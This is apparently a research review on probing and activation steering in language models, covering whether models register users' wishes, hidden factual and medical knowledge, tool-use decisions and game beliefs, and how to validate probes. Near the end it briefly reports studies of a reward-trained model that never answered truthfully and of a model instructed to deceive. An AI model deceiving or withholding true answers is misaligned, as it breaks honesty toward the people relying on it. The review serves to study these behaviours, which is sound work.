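The people who wanted criticism asked for it outright, but those who wanted recognition made no request. The probe might detect only whether a message contains a request. In a further test, both groups made a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me" or "be blunt". At the best of three layers, the probe was right at least 95% of the time in each of four models. Word counts also did better in this test, at 69%, because people ask for celebration and for criticism in different words, but they were still far less accurate than the probe.

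Kwon also tested messages that implied the wish without stating it. For example, someone who says the object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone who plans to put it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. The probe told these messages apart with 87% to 95% accuracy in the six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

Mentioning a birthday present also makes a message warmer, so Kwon trained a probe for unstated wishes on warm messages only and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe evidently detected more than warmth, though in Llama-3.1-8B what it learned carried over only weakly to neutral messages.

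The distinction is present before instruction tuning. Kwon ran the probe on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained only to predict text, and it was right 99% of the time in both. This information helps predict how a conversation continues, because people respond differently to someone who is proud than to someone who asks for blunt criticism.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found a similar pattern in another setting. They asked models yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes to read the right answer from either the tokens of the text or the tokens of the model's reply. When they changed how they gave the instruction, the probe's accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way on the text, compared with 2.2 on the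 reply.

Only the information in the reply's tokens correlated with correct answers. Performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped the text's tokens from attending to the instruction, but it fell when they stopped all later tokens from doing so. Instruction-tuned models had much more of the relevant information in their reply tokens than base models did, but about the same amount in the text's tokens. Waldis and colleagues studied judgements about sentences, not people's wishes, but their results fit Kwon's: models can already extract the relevant information before instruction tuning, which mostly affects how they use it in the reply.

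### Replies that offer feedback anyway

Kwon next counted how often each model respected a wish for recognition, meaning that its reply did not offer feedback nobody had requested. Qwen2.5-3B often did offer it, for example with "I'd love to read your short story and provide feedback". The table shows the results for 60 messages and replies of up to 40 tokens, with and without steering towards recognition:

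| Wish respected (%) | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

Probes identified the request correctly in every message for all six models, but three of the models followed it only 57% to 65% of the time. The probes were therefore also correct on the messages whose replies ignored the request. The white bear experiment could not show this because Ramnauth and Scassellati kept only compliant replies.

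Size does not explain which models failed. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, did best, and Qwen2.5-32B respected the wish 78% of the time, slightly less often than the 14B version. Kwon suggests that the models differ in how readily they offer feedback by default.

A program scored the replies by looking for phrases that offer feedback or help. Kwon and two other people also rated 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and the program's scores matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. By the human ratings, Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish in 71% of unsteered replies and 100% of steered ones.

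The wish for recognition clearly reduced how often the three models offered feedback. They offered it on 35% to 43% of messages from people who wanted recognition, compared with 68% to 80% of messages from people who had asked for criticism. But something else, probably the habit of offering help, often outweighed the wish.

Whether these replies fail is also debatable. Someone who writes that they are proud of a birdhouse has not forbidden suggestions and may welcome an offer to look at it more closely. Kwon says that respecting the wish is not always the right response. The experiment shows that the models tell the two kinds of message apart much more reliably than they reply to them differently. How much that matters depends on how bad it is to offer feedback that nobody requested.

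### Steering compared with asking

To steer the model, Kwon added the direction the probe had learned at the last token of the text so far. The added vector was c times as long as the average activation at that layer. In Qwen2.5-3B at layer 30, 65% of replies respected the wish at c = 0, 82% at c = 0.5 and 98% at c = 1. At c = 1.5, the text became incoherent.

The effect of written instructions depended on how specific they were. Stating explicitly in the prompt what the person wanted raised the figure to 93%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 98% for steering, and combining the two raised it to 100%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%. Kwon attributes this to the model taking the instruction as encouragement to help.

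The gap narrowed considerably when the instruction was explicit. Qwen2.5-3B often missed a wish that the person only expressed, but usually complied when the prompt spelled out what to do about it. GPT-OSS-20B also did better in the car wash study when the prompt stated the hidden requirement. Kwon's experiment is therefore much better evidence about implied wishes than about plain instructions.

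Kwon first used the average difference between the two groups of messages, as Stolfo and colleagues did to build their vectors. This direction failed at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, and tended to increase unrequested feedback. Kwon then changed both the direction and the layer, which worked, but did not test which change was responsible.

The effect of steering seems to depend heavily on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but with steering at that layer only 67% of replies respected the wish, compared with 100% at layer 28. Kwon describes this as the model representing the wish several layers before acting on it. Kwon acknowledges that the same delay might appear for wishes that models do act on, but did not test this.

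Searching through layers can also produce a good result by chance, so for two models Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and measured the effect on the other half. The share of replies that respected the wish rose from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, Kwon used the same messages for both the search and the measurement.

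A comparison with random directions is less reassuring, because the learned direction changed only one more reply than the most effective random direction in each model. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, and steering it towards recognition produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. The most effective of 48 random directions of the same length gave a difference of 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 for the learned direction and 15 for the most effective random one.

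### How far the result extends

The steering effect in Qwen2.5-3B largely disappears in longer replies. Of 24 replies steered towards recognition, 3 offered feedback when the limit was 45 tokens, and 17 did when it was 100. The model began by congratulating the person and then went back to making suggestions, so the 98% describes the opening of a reply better than the whole reply. The effect lasted better in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering still changed what the model wrote after the first sentence.

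Kwon found a comparable gap with one other wish. When people wanted to vent rather than receive solutions, Qwen2.5-3B gave no advice in 70% of replies without steering and 98% with it. Llama-3.1-8B gave none in 88% without steering. The messages for this wish were easier to tell apart by their words, and the word-count baseline reached 79%.

The third contrast was between people who implied that they wanted support and people who implied that they wanted help. The probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, against 57% for word counts, but steering did no better than random directions. Evidently, a model can register what someone wants even when this method can't make the model act on it.

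Kwon, an independent researcher, worked alone and wrote all the messages. The main result also held on 23 that were less formulaic. The models all date from 2023 and 2024. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and Kwon did not try steering it. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers cannot run the same probes on them.

Steering also worked against the opposite request. When Kwon applied the push towards recognition to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the smaller Qwen models and from 80% to 12% in the other, with most replies offering congratulations instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 68% to 42%.

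The added direction worked like a new instruction to treat everyone as if they wanted recognition, even people who had asked for criticism. If steering had only helped the models act on what they had registered, those people should still have received criticism. The patching experiment by Li and colleagues had a more selective effect. In Qwen3-14B, the transplanted activation greatly raised the odds of the right answer when the scenario contained the hidden requirement, but changed them by a factor of only about two when the researchers had removed it.

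## What do models know that their answers do not show?

A model can fail to use facts and judgements it acquired in training, as well as the requests in a prompt. Probes can often detect the right answer in a small open model's activations even when the model then gives a wrong one. Researchers call this latent or hidden knowledge and have found signs of it in factual questions, medical triage, tool use and games. The gap between what probes detect and what models answer is smaller than some published figures suggest, because those figures compare different measures. In the most detailed medical test, changing the activations corrected only a minority of the errors.

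### Early work on latent knowledge

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using any labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so a direction that tracks truth should give them opposite scores. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues made models' answers more truthful by steering the models along directions associated with truthfulness. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a classifier trained on a model's internal states could help pick out its better answers.

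These studies did not settle what it would mean for a model to know more than it expresses. A model may answer a question wrongly once and correctly the next time, so a single answer is poor evidence of what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculate

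K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the candidates for the location of the Empire State Building are "NYC", "New York City", "Boston", "Chicago" and "Paris". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. If the only mistake is to rank "Boston" above "New York City", K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The definition works with any method of scoring answers. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

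Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a judge model to mark them. The internal score came from a probe applied to the activations for a question together with a candidate answer. In all three models, K was higher for the internal score than for every external score. The average relative gain was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

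The probe also did better than an external score that, like the probe, tested whether the model could recognise a correct answer. This score was the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether a candidate answer was correct. The probe's advantage is therefore probably not just due to recognising an answer being easier than producing it, as is usually the case for people as well as models.

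For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, so the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had never written it. Sampling more answers is therefore a poor way to reach this knowledge. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved accuracy by a relative 12%. A further 40% improvement was not possible because the model never wrote the answers that the probe would have chosen.

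Unlike the external scores, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types as the test questions, which gave it an advantage. The test questions concerned other facts, so the probe could not have memorised their answers, but it may have learned what correct answers of each type tend to look like. Part of the 40% may therefore come from the labelled examples.

### Medical hazards in patient messages

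In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has hidden knowledge and whether that knowledge can be used to correct its mistakes. They used 400 short patient cases; physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign. The hazards included severe allergic reactions and dangerous drug combinations, but also privacy problems and patients not taking their prescriptions.

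The prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each message contained a hazard that required action and, if so, what to do. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider" and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (a sensitivity of 45.1%) and raised a false alarm in 40 of the 256 benign cases.

Basu and colleagues also trained probes to predict the physicians' judgements from Qwen's activations, averaged over the input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, had an AUROC of 98.2% on cases outside its training data. The researchers subtracted 45.1% from 98.2% and concluded that the model had a 53-point gap between what it knows and what it does.

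The subtraction doesn't work because the two numbers measure different things. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks hazards above benign cases, regardless of the threshold for raising an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that score above that threshold. Suppose a classifier gives four hazards scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and two benign cases scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Every hazard ranks above every benign case, so the AUROC is 100%. If the classifier raises an alarm only above 0.5, its sensitivity is 50%, and the subtraction gives a 50-point gap even though both numbers come from the same classifier.

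Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were correct in 281, a difference of 26 percentage points. Even if all 15 of the probe's mistakes were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards.

The phrase search also undercounted Qwen's detections. For example, it missed replies that advised the care coordinator to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program counted 105 detected hazards instead of 65, which reduces the probe's lead to between 24 and 39 hazards, or 17 to 27 percentage points.

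Part of the probe's success may also come from how the cases were sourced. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 were real messages with only 12 hazards. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would be right 80% of the time without any medical judgement, compared with 70% for Qwen by the original count. Its AUROC would be about 0.83.

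This cannot explain the whole result. In about a quarter of the pairs of one hazard case and one benign case, physicians wrote both cases, so the probe could not use the source to tell them apart. If the AUROC covers all 400 cases together, the probe ranked at least about 92% of these physician-written pairs correctly, even if all its ranking errors were among them.

It is less clear how much medical understanding the ranking required. The probe's AUROC was already 96% in the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so the wording itself may supply much of the information. Kwon compared probes with a classifier based on word counts, but Basu and colleagues report no such comparison.

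### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues next tried to make the models detect the hazards they had missed. The table shows how many misses each intervention corrected and how many earlier detections it lost.

| Intervention | Model | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
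| Sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. Researchers can set the strength of each concept from 0 to 1. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. Switching these concepts off gave the best result, which is unexpected if they help the model recognise hazards. Switching off randomly chosen concepts did no worse.

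The changes look much like what would happen if Steerling wrote new replies. It had detected 47 of the 132 physician-written hazards, or 36%. If each new reply had the same chance of detecting a hazard regardless of the old one, about 36% of the misses would become detections and about 64% of the detections would become misses. With random concepts turned off, 31% of the misses became detections and 62% of the detections became misses.

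The concepts also had very little influence to begin with, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01. Because Basu and colleagues did not train a probe on Steerling, its failure is weak evidence about whether hidden knowledge can correct a model's answers.

For the second intervention, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's activations at layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average values in detected cases, then to twice those values. Neither setting changed any output. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A technical fault could also explain the result, because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so running the model on its reconstructions would normally change at least some wording.

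Activation patching and the truthfulness vector are nearly the same method in this study. In the car wash experiment, patching meant copying an activation from one run into another, but here both methods add a direction to the last token's activation. Both compute that direction by subtracting the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, much as Stolfo and colleagues built their vectors. Patching uses layer 22 and the truthfulness vector uses layer 23. At strength 5, patching produced a net gain of 11 detections and the truthfulness vector a net gain of 10. A random direction at that strength corrected three misses and lost nine detections, so the learned directions probably did more than disturb the model. At strength 1, the learned directions were about as ineffective as random ones.

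The truthfulness vector did best at strength 10, raising detections from 65 to 80. This gain may overstate the vector's value, because the researchers computed the direction from the same hazards they used to test it and did not finish the comparison with a random direction at this strength. More importantly, the published figures for corrections and losses cover only hazards. A model that raised an alarm in reply to every message would correct all 79 misses and lose no correct detections, so the gain means little without the number of new false alarms.

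In other ways, the test may understate what steering could achieve. The net gain was still rising at strength 10, the highest setting tested. Basu and colleagues steered along the direction from missed hazards to detected ones. They never tried the direction from benign cases to hazards, which was only moderately similar (a cosine similarity of 0.50). Their results show that these interventions left most errors in place, but don't rule out that the information the probe found could help correct them.

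They also tried an ordinary prompt with an added reminder to look carefully for signs of urgency, such as drug interactions, allergic reactions and suicidal thoughts. They show the result in a chart without stating how many misses the reminder corrected. They tested it only on Steerling, so we don't know whether it would have helped Qwen, the model with the measured gap. This matters because spelling out what was wanted closed much of the gap in Kwon's experiment.

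A more practical option may be to leave the model alone and use the probe as a warning system, as Basu and colleagues suggest. The probe could refer a case to a person when it detects a hazard that is missing from the reply. It would first need testing on hazards and benign cases from the same source.

### Deciding when to use a tool

Tool use is a clearer example of hidden information that could improve a model's behaviour, because the model only has to choose between using a tool and answering directly. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, first worked out which questions each of four small models could answer alone. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong.

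They then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models' decisions about whether to use the tool did not match whether they needed it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of cases, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed in 39.0%.

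Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model needed a tool. On new questions, they forced the model to start a tool call if the probe predicted a need and prevented one otherwise.

| Decisions that did not match the need (%) | Model decides | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 |
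| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7 | 15.9 |

The decisions improved in all four cases without the models having to learn anything new. Many of the mismatches occurred even on questions where the probe was highly confident that the model did or did not need a tool.

The probe may have learned to detect hard problems rather than read the model's own estimate of its ability, because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is often visible in its length and the size of its numbers. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about difficulty. The study measured whether decisions matched needs, not how many more answers would be correct. Some mismatches are harmless, because a model that uses a calculator for a sum it could do alone will still get the right answer.

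Asking the models directly did not reveal the same information. When they had to say, before answering, whether they needed a tool, their judgements on arithmetic scored only 0.07 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need a tool for any of the factual questions, which was often wrong, and then never used the search tool.

Cheng and colleagues steered the models by pushing their activations along a direction associated with calling a tool, or in the opposite direction to prevent a call. This corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, depending on the model and task, which shows that the models were capable of making the calls they had missed. But the researchers chose the direction knowing which decisions were mistaken, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would make better choices by themselves.

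In the last layers, the direction for *needing* a tool was nearly perpendicular to the direction for *calling* one. Unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle fits the idea that the need has little influence on the decision, but it can't rule out a connection. Finding out whether a model uses information that a probe can read requires a separate test.

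### Beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what models believe with what they do in simple games. In each round, the model and its opponent both choose A or B, and the prompt gives the points for every combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability p, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The expected payoff of playing A is

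E(A) = p × u(A, A) + (1 − p) × u(A, B)

where u(A, B) is the number of points the model gets when it plays A and the opponent plays B. Suppose A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If p is 0.7, A is worth 4.8 points on average and B is worth 3.6, so the model should play A.

The researchers estimated each model's belief about p by training a probe on its activations just before it chose and, separately, by asking it to state the opponent's strategy. They then calculated the best choice for each belief and compared that choice's payoff with the payoff from the model's own play.

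Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had acted on the probe's estimate. For Llama, this would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. The models would also have earned more by acting on their *stated* beliefs.

The 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the models' play. They averaged over the probabilities a model gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 90% chance would still score slightly lower than a rule that always chose it. But the conclusion held when they scored only the model's most probable action.

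The models' stated beliefs are stronger evidence than the probe result that the models failed to use what they knew. The opponent's strategy is roughly the share of earlier rounds in which it played A, and a simple predictor that saw only the game's history did almost as well as the probe. The probe may therefore have calculated that share itself from traces of individual rounds. This objection doesn't apply to the stated beliefs, because the models produced them.

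The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any calculation. A model may estimate p well and still be bad at comparing expected payoffs when it must answer at once, even though, as Sobotka and colleagues point out, the choice requires only one such comparison. Some of the lost payoff may therefore reflect a lack of skill.

A bias toward the letter A also interfered with the models' choices. When A was the best action, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower probability. They still favored the letter A when the researchers switched the order of the options. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

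Steering also had a limited effect. Pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer closed model that the researchers could study only through its replies, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

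### How large is the problem in large models?

Evidence about the largest closed models has to come from what they write. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. A program that used no language model compared their answers with treatment guidelines and published cases.

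The written reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer was not correct in 3.1% of the decisions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest rate of any model, and 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, the highest. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean better performance, since Gemini also had the fewest correct answers on the guideline questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low rate to a tendency to commit to some action, often the wrong one.

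The gap accounts for a minority of errors: about 13% of Qwen 3.6-Plus's failures and about 4% of Gemini's, calculated from the published scores. On 42.1% of the decisions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer.

A model's mention of the correct step is also weak evidence that it knows the step is correct. In one common pattern, a model listed two or three acceptable treatments, including the right one, and then asked for more information instead of choosing. It may not have known which treatment suited the patient. The paper's description of the output format puts the decision before the reasoning. If the models wrote them in that order, they may have mentioned the correct step only after deciding.

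The measure can also miss knowledge that a model holds but never writes down. The range of 3.1% to 9.1% is therefore a rough estimate of one visible kind of gap. We can't compare it directly with the gap of 17 to 27 points in the medical triage study, which used a probe and a much smaller model.

### Stored knowledge and ignored instructions

In these failures, as in ignored instructions, the model has information that could have improved its reply, but the reply doesn't reflect it. Habits can interfere in both cases: a preference for the letter A can affect how a model plays, and a habit of offering feedback can override someone's wish for recognition.

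The main difference is that an instruction specifies what to do with the information. "Do not use the word step" includes both the word and the requirement to avoid it. Qwen's medical prompt requested hazards requiring action, but it didn't specify that a privacy problem or a missed prescription should count as one. The tool-use study defined a need for a tool as at least one failure in ten attempts, a standard the models had no access to. The probes learned these standards from labelled examples that the models were never given.

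Some of the difference between a probe and a reply may therefore arise because the prompt did not make clear what the researchers wanted. Stating the standard in the prompt would test this, and the car wash study suggests that it can help. The games suggest that it won't always be enough, because their prompts already included an instruction to maximise points, and adding the belief the models needed did not consistently raise their scores.

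## Does a successful intervention prove that the model understood?

Experiments with probes and steering invite the following argument:

1. A probe can read the instruction from the model's activations.
2. The model's reply breaks the instruction.
3. When researchers add a matching direction to the activations, the model complies.
4. Therefore the model understood the instruction and failed only to act on it.

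A successful intervention doesn't prove that the model understood the instruction. Successful steering usually shows that the model had the skill to comply, because adding one vector is unlikely to teach it a new skill. But the model may not have understood the instruction in the run that failed, since the vector could have supplied whatever was missing.

The first two premises also have to be true of the same replies. Suppose a probe is right about 90 of 100 prompts and the model breaks the instruction on 10. Those 10 could be the same 10 that the probe got wrong, and the argument would then apply to none of the replies. Kwon's probes avoid this problem because they classified every message in the main test correctly, but few probes are that accurate.

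### Control tasks for probes

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so the probe can learn something that the model itself never worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

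selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can do nearly as well by memorising.

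*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too artificial. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. Pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task, which is not true of most language tasks.

More recent controls are closer to the real task. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected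 more than position.

The same design could test whether Heo and colleagues' probes learned only which kinds of instruction are easy. If researchers shuffled the success and failure labels within each kind, a probe that recognises only the kind of instruction would do no better than a control trained on the shuffled labels.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can pass every control and still detect something that has no effect on the model's reply. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) gives an example from economic decisions. People tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a settled one. To look for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett computed the average difference in layer 18 activations across 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an open outcome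 and the other a settled one.

The resulting direction separated new prompts well: the settled outcome scored higher in 91% of validation pairs, and in 81% of the casino and finance pairs that asked the model to make a decision. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along this direction on 648 of the decision prompts, where it had to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both choices at all five steering strengths. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open". If the direction controlled the wager, pushing in opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

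In another test, the model had to label each scenario as "realized" or "paper". Averaged over three steering strengths, one of which was zero, it chose "realized" for 16.9% of the settled scenarios and 13.7% of the open ones. It could barely tell them apart when asked, although its activations separated most of the pairs. The result is provisional because some of these prompts repeated the instruction by mistake, but it suggests that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations even when the model shows very little understanding of it when questioned.

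Walsh and Barkett failed to steer the model, but they tested only one small model, at one layer and one token position, and they acknowledge that another layer might have worked. Other papers report similar gaps between reading information from a model and steering with it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the link between a concept and its parent category was readable in four models, but in Qwen3-14B the directions that carried it only weakly affected the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a reward-trained model that never answered truthfully when the prompt presented it with a rival. Adding a direction that perfectly separated true from false produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each steering strength.

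The direction that is easiest to decode may also be the wrong one to steer. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-70B distinguished headings for code from headings for reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along a different direction had more effect on whether the model used a tool. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested features from a sparse autoencoder in a model instructed to tell the truth or deceive. The features closest to a truth probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. Features selected for both their direction and how they were activated changed it in 17.6%.

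These results also mean that failed steering along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model does not use the information. The model may use it through another direction or at another layer.

### Four other explanations for successful steering

If steering restores compliance, it may have let the model act on an understanding it already had. At least four other explanations could account for the same improvement, and each requires a different control.

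| Other explanation | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance of the activations would have helped | Random and unrelated directions of the same length |
| The best of many layers and strengths succeeded by luck | Choosing the layer and strength on some prompts and measuring the effect on others |
| The vector acted like a better-worded prompt | A comparison with an explicit, reworded or repeated instruction |
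| The vector supplied a signal that the model had not computed | The same vector on prompts without the instruction, and a push no larger than the natural change in activations |

The first explanation is often easy to exclude. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative push along this direction to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect. In all six models tested, the learned direction's effect was at least four percentage points larger than that of these controls.

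Random directions are a weak control, though, because most are largely unrelated to anything the model represents. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, also tested directions taken from other tasks. They gave a Qwen model examples of verbs in the present and past tense, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered the model towards giving the past tense. On their scale, 1 is the effect of copying in activations from the correctly ordered prompt at every remaining layer.

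The vector for the task scored 0.54 and a random direction of the same length scored 0.18. But three directions with some other structure scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the task's vector. The same method did give a specific effect in Llama, where the task was to translate English into Spanish. The correct vector scored 0.82 there, and no alternative scored above 0.09. The random controls used by Kwon and by Basu and colleagues give similar reason for caution, since some random directions did almost as well as the learned ones.

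### Searching for the best setting

In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), searching for the best setting across 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Suppose that steering has no effect and that a model has a 50% chance of complying with each of 50 prompts. The compliance rate in a single run will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and the best of 110 independent runs would reach about 68% by luck. Real runs share the same prompts, so they are not independent and the inflation should be smaller, but it can still be large enough to be mistaken for a modest improvement.

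Hundia and colleagues chose their settings on one set of questions and measured the effect on another, which removes this bias. They also tested a way to choose layers without looking at steered replies at all. For each layer, they measured how cleanly the steering direction separates the two groups of training examples:

d′ = |difference between the group averages| / typical spread within a group

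On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best of them recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search. When the models wrote longer answers, it recovered 90% to 100%. Luck is therefore not the main reason steering works in these models, since where it will work can be predicted from the activations.

This measure describes a layer, not a particular reply. Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on a single example from the position of its activation along the steering direction, but the predictions were unreliable for longer answers. To show that a model understood an instruction in the run where it failed, researchers would need evidence about that run.

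### A vector as a stronger prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompts and steering vectors as two ways of shifting the same internal quantity. They call it the model's belief in a concept, such as having a psychopathic personality. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted the personality. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the personality is

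log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the model's starting tendency, N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the steering strength. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. The paper describes the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, which is how likely the concept was before any evidence.

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, sixteen examples add 4 to the log-odds. This brings them to −2, so the model gives the fitting answer 12% of the time. Steering at strength 1 adds another 2, which raises the rate to 50%. Without steering, reaching 50% would take 36 examples.

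The formula's predictions correlated with the model's average answers at r = 0.98 on data that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit. But the formula no longer holds when steering is very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The main experiments also used examples rather than written instructions and allowed only two possible answers.

If the formula holds for instructions too, the argument from steering to understanding has a weakness. The steering term adds the same amount whether the prompt contains sixteen examples or none. So when a vector pushes the model over the threshold, we can't tell whether the prompt had already moved it most of the way or had no effect.

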